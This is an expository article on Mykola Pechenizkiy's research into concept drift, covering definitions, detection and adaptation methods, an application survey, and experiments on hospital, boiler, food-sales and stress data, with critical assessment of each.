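# Mykola Pechenizkiy on concept drift in real-world applications and deployed systems

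## What concept drift is and how Pechenizkiy came to study it

Concept drift is change over time in the data a predictive model learned from, or in the relationships within that data. A predictive model uses known facts about a case, such as an applicant's income or a sensor reading, to estimate something unknown, such as whether the applicant will repay a loan. It learns its rule from past cases that each have a label, the true answer. Standard methods assume that future cases will resemble those past ones. When they don't, the predictions can go wrong even though nobody has changed the code. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, credits the term to a 1986 paper by Schlimmer and Granger.

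Mykola Pechenizkiy, a data-mining researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, has worked on concept drift since the mid-2000s. His 2005 doctorate, from Jyväskylä in Finland, was on a different subject, extracting useful inputs from raw data. Pechenizkiy's *Curriculum Vitae* (2010) records a stay that summer with the machine learning group at Trinity College Dublin, where Alexey Tsymbal worked. The same year the two of them, with Pádraig Cunningham and Seppo Puuronen, wrote *Dynamic Integration of Classifiers for Tracking Concept Drift in Antibiotic Resistance Data*, a report on predicting which antibiotics would still work against hospital infections. Pechenizkiy moved to Eindhoven in 2006 and led a project there from 2008 to 2012, funded by the Dutch research funder NWO. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Handling Concept Drift in Adaptive Information Systems*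 describes the project's case studies on food wholesale, an industrial boiler and stress detection. The project paid for Jorn Bakker's doctorate, and Indrė Žliobaitė collaborated throughout.

Two surveys cover this work alongside that of other researchers. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013), which Pechenizkiy wrote with four others, reviews the methods; the journal version came out in 2014. *An overview of concept drift applications* (Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama, 2016) describes where drift occurs in practice. The chapter is dedicated to Tsymbal, who had died in 2014 at 39. Pechenizkiy now holds the data mining chair at Eindhoven University of Technology and directs its Center for Safe AI, according to the university's page *Mykola Pechenizkiy*.

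### Real and virtual drift

The methods survey writes X for a model's inputs and y for the quantity it predicts. Their joint distribution, p(X, y), gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. Concept drift has occurred between times t0 and t1 if, for at least one X,

p_t0(X, y) ≠ p_t1(X, y).

The joint distribution p(X, y) is the product p(X) · p(y|X), and either factor can change. The first factor, p(X), describes how often each input occurs, and the second, p(y|X), describes how likely each outcome is given the input. Real drift is a change in p(y|X), so that the same input now calls for a different prediction. Virtual drift is a change in p(X) while p(y|X) stays the same.

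In an invented example, a lender's model uses only one input, whether a borrower's income is low or high. Low-income borrowers default 10% of the time and high-income borrowers 2%, and the model estimates both rates correctly. The groups borrow in equal numbers, so 6% of all loans default. Then the lender opens branches in poorer districts, and the mix becomes 80% low-income and 20% high-income. The overall default rate rises to 8.4% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%). This is virtual drift, because the mix of borrowers has changed but the model's estimate for each group is still correct.

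If the mix stays equal but a large employer closes, and default among low-income borrowers doubles to 20%, the total default rate rises to 11%. This change is real drift, and it makes the model badly wrong for half of the lender's customers, because it still predicts 10% for low-income borrowers. The total rose in both examples, so the lender cannot tell from the total alone which problem it has. It has to compare predicted with actual defaults inside each group. Checking the application forms would not help, because the applicants look the same as they did before the closure.

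Pechenizkiy's own publications differ on whether the distinction matters in practice. The antibiotic report calls it "not important" which kind of drift occurs, since the model has to change in all cases. Žliobaitė's 2010 overview also sets the distinction aside, because p(y|X) depends, through Bayes' rule, on how the inputs are distributed within each outcome. But the slides of a talk in Sydney, *Predictive Analytics on Evolving Data Streams* (Pechenizkiy, 2017), say that "changes that affect the prediction decision require adaptation". This follows the methods survey, which says that "only" such changes require it.

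The disagreement is partly about the term "virtual concept drift". Tsymbal and colleagues used it for the need to change a model because the data distribution has changed, which makes their conclusion true almost by definition. The abstract of the 2008 journal version, *Dynamic integration of classifiers for handling concept drift* (Tsymbal, Pechenizkiy and colleagues), uses the term the same way. The methods survey lists several incompatible meanings from the literature before defining it as a change in p(X). Under that definition, the loan model does not need to be changed after the new branches open.

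The older view has some merit, though, because real models are more accurate for some cases than others. If the lender had seen very few low-income borrowers in training, its estimate for them might be several points off. That error matters little while they are rare, but a great deal once they make up 80% of the business. The antibiotic report gives the same reason, that the model's error may no longer be acceptable with a new mix of cases.

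The 2017 rule still seems the better guide because it focuses on what the model is for. If the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 15%, a correct update from 10% to 20% reverses the decision for every low-income applicant. If the limit is 5%, the lender was already refusing them, and even real drift would not change its decisions.

### Sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring change

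The definition compares two moments but doesn't specify how the change between them happens. The remedy depends on this, and both Žliobaitė's overview and the methods survey distinguish four patterns. Sudden drift replaces one relation with another all at once, as when a chemical plant swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. Incremental drift happens in many small steps, as when the old sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new relations alternate for a while, with the new one appearing more and more often. The survey's example is a newspaper reader whose interest shifts from houses to holiday homes but who still returns to houses for some time.

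A recurring concept is an earlier relation that returns, as seasonal patterns do. Žliobaitė counts seasonal changes as drift only when their timing is uncertain. Ice-cream sales, for example, peak every summer, but the week the peak starts depends on the weather, so a model can get the timing wrong.

A single odd reading is an outlier and requires no adaptation (any change made to a model in response to drift), but the first few cases of a gradual drift look like outliers too. The four patterns do not cover every possible drift. Žliobaitė points out that even with only two relations to switch between, a run of t cases allows 2^t different sequences. According to Gama and colleagues, many methods assume sudden change that never reverses, while real data often mix several types. Pechenizkiy drew the same contrast between research and practice in Sydney, using personalised news as his example.

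### Four families of response

The 2016 survey sorts the remedies by whether the system waits for a signal before it adapts and whether it keeps one model or several. An ensemble is a set of models from which the system picks one or whose predictions it combines.

| | Adapts on a signal | Adapts all the time |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Detectors | Forgetting |
| Several models | Contextual ensembles | Dynamic ensembles |

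Forgetting is the simplest way to handle drift. The system retrains at regular intervals on a sliding window of the most recent data and drops anything older. A short window adapts to change faster than a long one, but it gives a worse model in stable periods because it has less data to train on. A more gradual version keeps every case but weights it by exp(−λj), where j is its age in steps. A larger λ means faster forgetting, and λ = 0 means none. Both versions forget at the same rate whether or not anything has changed.

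Drift detectors avoid that waste by running a statistical test on the incoming data or the model's errors. Training data can accumulate until the test detects a change. The system then discards the old data and trains a new model on the latest. The system will keep using an outdated model if the test misses a change, and will lose good data after a false alarm.

Dynamic ensembles combine the votes of several models and keep adjusting the weight of each vote. In Dynamic Weighted Majority, a method by Kolter and Maloof that the methods survey describes, the system multiplies a model's weight by a constant below 1 each time the model gets a case wrong. With a constant of one half, three mistakes cut the weight to an eighth of its original value. If the combined vote is also wrong, the system adds a new model with weight 1. It deletes models whose weight falls below a threshold.

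Contextual ensembles choose a model based on the characteristics of the incoming case. The system divides its training data into groups, finds the best model for each, and gives a new case to the model for the group it resembles. Pechenizkiy includes dynamic integration, the technique used in the antibiotic study, in this category. It weights or selects models separately for each case by their accuracy on similar cases. Both kinds of ensemble have an advantage when concepts recur, because they may still have a model that fitted last winter when winter returns, while a system with a single model permanently discards the old one at each update.

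Žliobaitė and colleagues doubt that any one technique could suit all applications, or that it would be desirable to look for one.

### The Drift Detection Method

*Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, introduced the Drift Detection Method in 2004. The detector is simple, and its weak point affects much of the field. The methods survey places it under statistical process control, the family of charts that factories use to monitor product quality.

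The model makes a prediction, the label arrives, and the detector records a hit or a miss. After i cases, it computes the error rate p, the share of misses so far, and the standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i), which measures how far p might stray by chance. While the data are stable, p should fall or level off as the model learns. The detector therefore stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. When p + s rises to p_min + 2 s_min, the detector issues a warning and the system starts storing cases. When p + s reaches p_min + 3 s_min, the detector declares drift and the system trains a new model on the cases since the warning. If the error falls back before then, the system treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model. The statistics behind the thresholds need more than about 30 cases.

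Suppose the error rate reaches its low point of 0.10 after 400 cases. Then s_min = √(0.10 × 0.90/400) = 0.015, the warning level is 0.13 and the drift level is 0.145. Now suppose the world changes and the model starts to err on 20% of new cases. Because p is an average over the whole record, it rises slowly. If the errors come at exactly that rate, the warning comes after about 73 more cases and the drift signal after about 180, which leaves roughly 107 cases for training the replacement. A longer record of good performance makes the detector even slower. If the low point came after 4,000 cases, the drift signal would take over 400 more cases.

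The method also cannot identify which kind of drift it has found. In the loan example, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is wrong 6% of the time before the new branches open and 8.4% afterwards. Given a long enough record, the detector would signal drift, although neither group's behaviour has changed.

In its original tests, the detector cut the final error of a neural network on all eight artificial datasets with known changes, in one case from 35.1% to 0.2%. A perceptron, the simplest of the three kinds of model tested, gained little and did slightly worse with it on three of the eight. The detector raised no alarm when used with a decision tree on census data from a single point in time, where no drift should exist.

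The test on real data used 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market of New South Wales, and the model had to predict how the price would move relative to its recent average. On the last day in the records, a decision tree trained on the data that the detector selected was wrong 10.4% of the time, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data and 12.5% for one trained on the last year. But a day has only 48 half-hours, so these figures represent five, nine and six mistakes. The test on the last week is more reliable because it has 336 cases. The error rates there were 19.9% with the detector's selection, 23.5% with all the data and 24.7% with the last year's. The best training period that the researchers could find with hindsight gave 19.0%. Nobody knew when these data drifted, or whether they did, so the result is evidence that the detector picks good training data,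 but not that it dates changes correctly.

Detecting drift this way requires labels. The 2004 paper notes that earlier detectors have the drawback of needing feedback on the true answer, which some applications supply only in part, but its own method needs that feedback too. For food sales, the label comes with the next day's figures. Gama and colleagues observe that in credit scoring it typically takes a fixed period, such as a year, to learn who went bankrupt. The time between a prediction and its label is called the label delay. A lender that makes ten loans a day would gather the 180 cases of the worked example in 18 days, but with a label delay of a year, the drift signal would come only after the outdated model had judged about 3,800 applicants.

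## The 2016 survey: where drift appears and how applications differ

Žliobaitė and colleagues reject a single remedy for drift because applications differ in label delay and many other ways. But they also argue that seemingly unrelated applications can share properties and need similar treatment, so a method for one might work in another. To judge when a method will transfer, researchers need to describe applications systematically, and the 2016 survey's main contribution is a list of properties for doing so.

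### The three dimensions

The properties fall under three headings: data and task, characteristics of change, and operational settings.

"Data and task" covers what the model has to do and what data it has. A model that predicts a number, sorts cases into classes or ranks options learns from labelled examples. Fraud detection is harder to set up this way, because a bank has plenty of normal transactions but doesn't know what the next fraud will look like. Grouping customers by their habits involves no true answers. Data can arrive one case at a time or in batches, and values can be missing at random or systematically.

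Characteristics of change include its source, speed and predictability. The source may be an adversary who changes tactics, a shift in personal preferences or a change in the population, as when most people's salaries fall in a crisis. It may also be an environment too complex to model fully, such as the terrain a driverless vehicle must cross. The survey's examples of predictability range from financial markets, which it treats as completely unpredictable, to the summer rise in ice-cream sales. A financial crisis that an outside early-warning system might signal falls in between. A system can prepare for predictable changes but can only react to the others.

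Operational settings determine what feedback a system gets on its predictions, and when. Labels may arrive at the next time step, after a fixed or variable delay, or on request, as when a mail program asks the user whether a message was spam. They may be objective, such as whether a company is bankrupt, or a matter of opinion, such as whether an article was interesting. Sometimes no label ever arrives, which *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) treats as an infinite delay. In his Sydney talk, Pechenizkiy said personalised news services may have only proxies for the true label.

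Applications also differ in how quickly they must make decisions and how costly their errors are. A bank must stop a fraud at once but can take a week or two to decide on a loan. An error in timing can cost more in one direction than the other. If a wholesaler forecasts a peak in food sales too early, it can still sell the extra stock later, but if it forecasts the peak too late, the surplus is thrown away.

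### Three groups of applications

Žliobaitė and colleagues then sort applications into three groups and list the properties each group is most likely to have. The table below combines their ratings with their descriptions of each group.

| | Monitoring and control | Information management | Analytics and diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, network intrusion, industrial processes | Recommendation, search, spam filtering | Credit, demand, medicine |
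| Main source of change | Adversaries, complex environments | Preferences | Population |
| Time scale of drift | Seconds or minutes | Days or weeks | Months or years |
| Usual form | Sudden | Sudden or gradual | Incremental |
| Arrival of labels | Fixed delay | On request | Real time |
| Type of label | Objective | Subjective | Objective |

In monitoring and control, a system watches or runs an automated activity. A chemical plant, for example, is affected by more factors than any model can include. If product quality depends on who supplies the raw materials, a model trained with one supplier may lose accuracy as soon as the plant switches to another. An intrusion detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it has to handle changes in how legitimate users behave as well as new attacks.

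Information management applications organise documents or products for people whose interests change. Analytics and diagnostics applications assess the state of a person, a company or an economy, and drift there usually follows slow changes in the population. This group also includes biometric identification, where drift can occur when, for example, people grow beards.

The survey lists decision speed and the cost of errors as properties but does not rate the groups on either. Žliobaitė had done so in 2010, in an earlier version of the scheme that had robotics as a fourth group. In that version, monitoring needed fast decisions and its errors were moderately serious. Credit and diagnosis allowed time to decide, but errors were very serious. A bad film recommendation did little harm, and even the viewer might not be sure it was bad.

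### How reliable the groups are

Žliobaitė and colleagues assigned the properties using their "subjective judgement". They illustrate the groups with about fifty published studies but describe no search procedure and say the list is not exhaustive. Pechenizkiy co-wrote two of the three studies they present in detail, one on an industrial boiler and one on antibiotic resistance.

A few clearly different cases are enough to show that applications have different needs, but a collection like this can't show how common drift is or how much harm it does. Researchers tend to publish on drift where they have found it or expect it, and the survey doesn't count the models that ran for years without trouble.

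The entries for label arrival show how rough the survey's judgements are. Labels for analytics and diagnostics are listed as real-time, but according to the text, credit labels arrive after a fixed delay, such as a year, and antibiotic labels after a variable one that depends on the hospital's size and patient flow. In 2010, Žliobaitė had marked the labels for credit and diagnostics as "delayed". The 2016 entry fits food-sales forecasting, where labels arrive the next day, so the mismatch is probably due to one column covering applications with very different delays.

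Moving credit scoring to another column would not solve the problem. The survey discusses credit scoring under monitoring, and lists bankruptcy prediction under monitoring in one table and under diagnostics in another. The monitoring group's fixed label delay would suit credit scoring, but its drift within seconds or minutes would not. The fixed delay does not suit all monitoring applications either, since the boiler has no true labels in operation. Spam filtering also fits its group poorly, because the survey uses it to illustrate learning against an adversary but places it in the group whose main source of change is preferences.

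They reply that contradictory examples "are always possible to find" in every area, and that they chose the most common properties. That is a fair defence for occasional exceptions, but credit and medicine are among the main examples of their group. A lender that trusted the table might install a detector that relies on labels arriving quickly. It would do better to ignore the columns and assess its own loans on each listed property.

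The lender would also have to consider the properties together. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes tests on artificial data that express label delay relative to the duration of the drift:

ρ = Δ/W,

where Δ is the label delay and W is the time the drift takes. The tests use ratios of 0.25, 1 and 2. At 0.25, the label arrives before the new relation has replaced the one behind the prediction. At 2, the old relation has gone completely by the time its label arrives, so the model trains on an answer that is already out of date. For a lender with a one-year delay, a shift in repayment habits over four years gives a ratio of 0.25, and a downturn that unfolds over six months gives 2. The same delay could be tolerable in one case and ruinous in the other.

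### Film recommendations

The survey's detailed example from information management is film recommendation, which became a popular research problem through a Netflix contest. Competitors had to predict how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. Drift comes from both films and customers. Films go in and out of fashion. Customers' tastes change, and their ratings also depend on their mood and on who is watching with them. Some people become stricter, so a three-star rating from them no longer means what it did. Sometimes another member of the household starts using the account.

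The data contained over 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by about 480,000 customers. Even so, about 99% of the possible customer-film pairs had no rating.

One simple way to handle drift is to forget old ratings, using either a sliding window or weights that shrink with age. Yehuda Koren, whose methods were central to the winning entry, tried shrinking the weights. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) reports that predictions improved as the weights shrank more slowly, and were best when the weights did not shrink at all.

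The reason is that old ratings contain information about films as well as about the person who gave them. Suppose a customer gave two war films five stars in the same week of 2001. Her taste may have changed since, but her ratings are still evidence that people who like one of the films tend to like the other. The system can use that evidence for somebody who joined yesterday. It has so few ratings per customer that it needs to keep hers.

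Koren kept all the ratings and modelled the drift instead. In his worked example, a simple prediction starts with the average of all ratings, 3.7 stars, adds 0.5 because *Titanic* is more popular than the average film, and subtracts 0.3 because the customer, Joe, is a harsh critic, giving 3.9. Koren let both adjustments change over time. The film's adjustment could change about every ten weeks, while the customer's had a gradual trend plus a separate correction for each day. If Joe gave unusually high marks one evening, the daily correction would account for this passing mood without distorting the estimate of his lasting taste.

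The 2010 version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* describes a model that predicts ratings from those of related films. Accounting for time reduced the model's error from about 0.900 to 0.8885 stars, on a measure that gives large misses extra weight. The winning team took almost three years to get from the 0.9514 of Netflix's own system to 0.8554, a reduction roughly eight times as large. Koren also looked for seasonal effects and found none with significant predictive power, although Žliobaitė and colleagues expect the popularity of some films to follow the seasons.

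Koren's finding does not hold for all recommenders. Verachtert, Michiels and Goethals (2022), in *Are We Forgetting Something?*, looked for the best training window on two news datasets and three from online shops. On the news data, which covered a week, most methods did best with only the last few hours. On the most stable shop data, most did best with nearly all of the 124 days available for training. The researchers also ran live tests on the boxes that list popular articles on two news websites. On the first site, shortening the window from three hours to one raised the click rate by 7%. On the second, a two-hour window did 7% to 8% better than windows of six and ten hours.

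Matuszyk, Vinagre and colleagues, including the survey's co-author João Gama, seem to contradict Koren more directly in *Forgetting Methods for Incremental Matrix Factorization in Recommender Systems* (2015). They found that selective forgetting improved predictions on eight datasets, one of them a sample of 1,000 Netflix customers. One of their methods keeps only each customer's latest ratings. Another ignores a rating that would change the customer's profile too sharply, since it may reflect a gift for someone else.

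The two results may be compatible. The system that Matuszyk and colleagues tested learns the characteristics of films in an initial phase and then retrains only the customers' profiles, so it can drop a customer's old ratings and still keep what it learned from them about the films. Koren shrank the weights of older ratings, which reduced their influence on everything the model learned.

The survey groups film, news and shop recommendations together, yet the best training window for them ranged from one hour to the full six years of the Netflix data. This supports the authors' view that no single method suits all drift. It also means that an application's group is a poor guide to how much old data to discard.

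### Business-process logs

Žliobaitė and colleagues mention process mining as a field that may add aspects their scheme lacks. An office that handles applications produces an event log, which records the steps it took in each case and their order. Process mining reconstructs the office's actual procedure from this log, usually assuming that the procedure stayed the same throughout. In *Dealing With Concept Drifts in Process Mining*, Bose, van der Aalst, Žliobaitė and Pechenizkiy call that assumption very unrealistic, based on their experience with more than 100 organisations.

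Concept drift has a wider meaning here, because the procedure itself changes. The model describes the procedure and makes no predictions, so there are no labels and no error rate to monitor. The researchers measure how strongly each step tends to follow each other step. They use a statistical test to compare one run of consecutive cases with the next, looking for points where the two differ more than chance would explain. The method works on a completed log and finds changes in the order of steps, but not in who carries them out.

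Bose and colleagues applied the method to 116 applications for permits to place advertisements, which a large Dutch municipality handled between 2003 and 2008. They found four likely change points, the clearest in October 2004. Before then, the municipality had checked only two of 43 applications for completeness; afterwards, the check was mandatory. However, the test compared only ten cases with the next ten, and the researchers report no independent record of when the rules changed. They had first tried the method on simulated insurance claims, for which they knew the true dates of the changes.

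## Experiments on hospital, boiler, food sales and stress data

Bose and colleagues had no official dates to check the changes they found against. Pechenizkiy and his co-authors had similar problems in four experiments on recorded data from a hospital, a boiler, a food wholesaler and five people at work. In each experiment, they replayed the records in time order, as if they were arriving live, and measured how well a model or a drift detector kept up.

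### Antibiotic resistance

The hospital data came from the Burdenko Institute of Neurosurgery in Moscow, where a laboratory tested bacteria from meningitis patients between 2002 and 2004. Each of the 4,430 records gives the result of testing one bacterium against one antibiotic (sensitive, intermediate or resistant), along with facts about the patient, such as age and days spent in intensive care. The model had to predict the result from the rest of the record.

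Tsymbal and colleagues studied local drift, which affects only some kinds of case. For example, one species may become resistant to one drug while everything else stays the same. Most ensembles at the time used weighted voting, which handles local drift poorly because it gives each model a single weight based on its overall accuracy on recent data.

In an invented example, an ensemble has two models. The old one was right 95% of the time until one species, which accounts for 30% of tests, became resistant. It now gets every test of that species wrong but is still right 95% of the time on the others, so its overall accuracy is 66.5%. The new model has been trained on little data and is right 80% of the time on everything. Weighted voting always selects the new model's prediction, so the ensemble is right 80% of the time. A system that used the new model for the changed species and the old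 one for the rest would be right 90.5% of the time (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 95%).

Dynamic integration makes that choice separately for each case. Tsymbal and colleagues trained one model on each block of data. In one set-up, the blocks were 90 days long and a new one started every 30 days. For a new case, the system finds the seven most similar cases with known results and checks which of them each model gets right. It estimates each model's local error from these results, giving closer cases more weight. Dynamic selection uses only the model with the lowest estimated error. Dynamic voting lets all the models vote, weighted by local accuracy. A combined method drops the models in the upper half of the error range and lets the rest vote.

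With Naïve Bayes, a simple model that treats each input as separate evidence, weighted voting had an average accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.69 for the best single model in the ensemble and 0.81 for the combined method. With decision trees, dynamic selection reached 0.82. That equalled the best conventional model, which the researchers had tested by cross-validation, holding out each tenth of the records in turn and training on the rest. The early ensembles had only a few models to choose from, and average accuracy rose above 0.85 once there were at least seven. In the 2008 journal version, Tsymbal and colleagues added artificial data with sudden and gradual drift, and dynamic integration again did better than voting.

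These results depend on labels that a hospital might not have in time. The seven similar cases came from the same block as the case being predicted, so with 90-day blocks the system could use results from weeks after the prediction. Some may even have come from the same sample, because the laboratory tests each bacterium against a series of antibiotics and records each test separately. The nearest cases could therefore include the same bacterium's response to a related drug, but in practice those results would arrive together. Cross-validation may have inflated the conventional model's results in the same way, by putting records from one sample in both the training and the test data.

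The researchers also left out an obvious comparison, which is to predict the most common result among the seven neighbours without using the models. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing models well and how much from having fresh labels for similar cases.

A newer French system is designed to help doctors choose a drug before the laboratory result arrives. In *Assessing Concept and Virtual Drift in a Deep Learning Model*, Vouriot, Rebaudet and colleagues (2026) trained the model on over 200,000 records from three hospitals. Given one resistant and one non-resistant case, it ranks them correctly about 92% of the time. The researchers monitor it with ADWIN, a drift detector that compares the average of older readings with that of newer ones. They apply ADWIN to the model's errors, which they can count only once results are in, and to the model's uncertainty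 estimates, which come with each prediction.

### Boiler fuel

The boiler experiment aimed to estimate how much fuel was left in a container. Uneven fuel and feeding make combustion fluctuate. If the control system fails to compensate, the plant loses efficiency and its parts wear out sooner, according to Pechenizkiy, Bakker and colleagues (2010), in *Online mass flow prediction in CFB boilers with explicit detection*. Eindhoven University of Technology notes on its project page that biomass makes the problem worse because it is less uniform than the coal it replaces.

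*Adaptive Training Set Formation*, Žliobaitė's 2010 doctoral thesis, which draws on joint work with Pechenizkiy and Bakker, describes data from a pilot boiler at VTT, a Finnish research centre, where a scale weighed the fuel container. The weight falls slowly as the boiler burns fuel and rises steeply when an operator refills the container by hand. The screws that mix and feed the fuel shake the scale, and jammed fuel causes sudden upward spikes in the measured weight. No sensor records when a refill starts or ends.

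The method removes the spikes and fits a curve to the readings since the last change between burning and refilling:

m(t) = m₀ + v₀t + ½at²,

where m₀ is the mass at the change, v₀ is how fast it was changing then, and a lets that speed vary. The speed varies because a full container packs fuel into the screw more densely than a nearly empty one. When a refill starts, the old curve no longer applies and the system has to begin a new one. It detects refills by comparing the average of the last eight seconds with the same average ten seconds earlier, and signals a change if the weight has risen by more than 100 grams.

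A spike looks like the first moments of a refill. The system can wait to see whether the rise lasts and cancel the alarm if it doesn't, but this delays the estimate sent to the control system. The boiler experts would accept a delay of ten seconds at most. With no delay, the detector found all 24 refills in recording A, which was used to tune it, but raised 26 false alarms. Waiting nine seconds removed all the false alarms. On the two test recordings, the same wait cut false alarms from 26 to 5 (recording B) and from 15 to 0 (recording C). The detector found six of the nine refills in B and all six in C, with or without the wait. It was much worse at detecting the end of a refill, because the change is less sharp. With no delay, it caught only 4 of the 15 endings in the test recordings within the ten seconds allowed.

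The true mass of fuel was unknown, so to measure the accuracy of the estimates, the researchers approximated it from the complete recordings. For each moment, they averaged the readings before and after it, which is impossible live because it requires later readings. They located the refills with ADWIN, which was too slow for live use, and a boiler expert checked the result by eye. The table gives the average error in grams, against this approximation, of estimates made with no delay.

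| | A (biomass, tuning) | B (biomass, test) | C (coal, test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New curve at each detected change | 29.4 | 20.9 | 13.0 |
| New curve at each constructed change point | 32.0 | 47.9 | 16.5 |
| Curve through the last 50 readings | 45.0 | 34.3 | 16.7 |
| Average of the last five readings | 51.9 | 45.3 | 33.9 |
| One curve through all the data | 1,269 | 1,310 | 1,021 |

The last row exaggerates the need for drift handling, because no single curve of this kind could fit repeated burning and refilling. The sliding window of 50 readings is a fairer comparison, and detecting changes reduced the error relative to it by 39% on B and 22% on C. During refills, which take up less than 2% of the time, a plain average of the last three readings was more accurate than the new method on all three recordings. This may be partly because the researchers used moving averages to construct the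 ground truth. They also removed spikes in much the same way in the method and in the ground truth, so the test could miss any mistake the two had in common.

The second row is the most surprising because starting a new curve at the constructed change points gave worse estimates than relying on a detector that missed refills and raised false alarms. Žliobaitė suggests that the change points may not be the best places to cut the data. Perhaps some false alarms helped by starting a new curve in the middle of a long burn that one curve fitted badly. Consistent with this, a nine-second delay on B removed most of the false alarms but raised the error from 20.9 to 31.4 grams.

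### Food sales

Sligro, a Dutch food wholesaler, forecast each product's weekly sales with a six-week moving average, which its staff then corrected by hand. Such a forecast lags a couple of weeks behind when sales rise at the start of a season. Meulstee and Pechenizkiy (2008), in *Food sales prediction*, tried dynamic integration and reported that it could beat the company's method. Adding data on weather, holidays and products with similar sales patterns improved the forecasts further.

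The later work examined which products are worth the effort. Žliobaitė's thesis describes tests on 538 products over 119 weeks, from July 2006 to October 2008, with 100 products held back for the final test. The baseline forecast was that next week's sales would equal this week's. A score of 1 means the same average error as this baseline, and lower is better.

On the other 438 products, the researchers compared three moving averages, including that simplest forecast, with four regression models that used extra information such as holidays and temperature. Even with hindsight, a moving average was best for 304 of the products. The researchers then trained a system that sorted products into four types by the shape of their sales history and used a different forecasting method for each type. It sorted only 47% of the test products correctly and did not beat the simplest forecast for any type.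 According to an estimate in the thesis, the sorting would have to be over 85% correct to be worthwhile.

So they simplified the task to two groups, "predictable" and "unpredictable" (later "random"). Predictable products get the more elaborate model, and the others get a simple forecast. The system also discards a product's earlier history if average sales more than triple, or fall to less than a third, from one year to the next. These changes came at New Year, and the researchers guessed that Sligro had renegotiated its contracts with suppliers. Brand mattered more to predictability than the type of product. One brand of toilet paper was among the six most predictable products, and another was among the six least predictable.

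The thesis reports a 5% improvement only for the 20 test products that the system classed as predictable, and the system sorted products using their full sales history, including the weeks to be forecast. In a more realistic test, it used only past sales. Compared with the simplest forecast, the average error across all 100 products was 1.4% higher when the system sorted them once, at the start, and 0.5% lower when it sorted them again every week and switched methods as needed. Žliobaitė also tested whether sorting on the latest year alone was better than using the whole history, which would suggest that products drift between groups. The scores were 0.9952 and 0.9953, too close to show a difference.

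The same results show that repeating last week's sales, instead of using a six-week average, would have cut Sligro's average error by nearly a quarter. The thesis does not emphasise this much larger gain. The six-week average scored 0.970 on the 20 predictable products but 1.383 on the other 80, or about 1.30 overall. The data don't include the staff's corrections, however, so the company's actual forecasts may have been better. In *Food wholesales prediction*, Bakker and Pechenizkiy (2009) also warn that averaging errors across products that behave differently can mislead.

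*Beating the baseline prediction in food sales* (Žliobaitė, Bakker and Pechenizkiy, 2012) presents the two-group approach partly as a way to control risk. The elaborate model did badly on the unpredictable products, with a score of 1.762, so the main benefit of sorting products is to avoid using that model on them. It is harder to judge whether the approach can handle recurring seasons, because two years of sales contain only one or two examples of each annual peak.

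### Stress

*What's your current stress level?* (Bakker, Pechenizkiy and Sidorova, 2011) treated stress as a drift problem. Five people wore a watch-like device during working hours for four weeks. It measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, four times a second. The researchers assumed that a person is either in a normal state or a stressed one, so that arousal, the start of stress, shows up as a change in the signal. They wanted to warn people early enough to change their habits.

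To remove brief disturbances, the researchers replaced each reading with the median of a short run of readings. They then kept the highest value for each minute, converted it to a scale from 1 to 5, and ran two drift detectors on the result. One fitted a simple curve to recent readings and looked for a change in its error. The other was ADWIN, which tries every way of splitting a window of readings into an older and a newer part and signals a change if their averages differ by more than

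ε = √((1/2m) · ln(4n/δ)), with m = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of readings in the two parts, n is their total, and δ sets how readily the detector gives an alarm.

The curve-fitting detector found 66% of the changes to within five minutes but raised many false alarms. ADWIN found 8%, missing small peaks and slow rises. Its formula makes short peaks hard to detect. For readings scaled from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.3, the value used for the boiler, a five-minute peak after 55 minutes of stable readings gives an ε of 0.85, so the peak has to cover most of the scale. With 30 minutes on each side of the change, a difference of 0.47 is enough.

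Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that the method could detect stress, because the researchers had marked the 368 "true" changes themselves by looking at the curves. Participants had also noted in their calendars whether meetings felt tense, annoying or pleasant, but the researchers didn't use these notes. Many peaks matched no meeting, and the stress of a meeting could show up before or after it.

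Conditions outside the laboratory caused most of the problems. Some people wore the device loosely or had dry skin, which broke the contact, and others often touched it. If it slipped, the signal took about 15 minutes to settle. Bakker and colleagues excluded 26 of their 72 recordings because the contact was poor or the signal hardly varied. (They report 56 remaining, although 72 minus 26 is 46.) Exercise and heat make people sweat, as stress does. After some peaks the signal never returned to its old level, which could mean lasting stress or just a new baseline. An expert also found the curves ambiguous. The researchers concluded that skin conductance alone may not be enough, and proposed adding a motion sensor and feedback from the wearer.

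### What replayed data can show

Replaying recordings allows a fair comparison of methods, because each one gets the same data in the same order. It is less useful for judging whether a detector has found real changes. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that nobody usually knows when real data drifted. Researchers often retrain the model at each alarm and check whether its predictions improve, but this confuses the quality of the detector with the model's ability to benefit from retraining. In the boiler experiments, for example, the estimates were better with a faulty detector than with the constructed change points.

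As a compromise, Cerqueira and colleagues propose taking real data, shuffling the cases to remove any existing drift, and introducing a change at a random point. In some tests they relabel all cases of one class, which is real drift. In others they rearrange the inputs or drop certain cases. They compared 14 detectors on seven datasets, with 50 trials per dataset and type of drift. Gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones. A detector that looked only at the inputs came first on every dataset when the inputs were suddenly rearranged, but its average rank was 13.1 out of 14 when only the labels suddenly changed. A hospital that relies on such a detector may therefore miss new resistance before the laboratory results arrive. On the same sudden label changes, ADWIN, applied to the model's errors, had an average rank of 7.1, and the older Drift Detection Method had 9.9.

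The benchmark has limits, which its authors acknowledge. Shuffling destroys seasons and trends, so the benchmark could not test a food sales method that relies on them. It also supplies each label immediately after the prediction, which often doesn't happen in practice.

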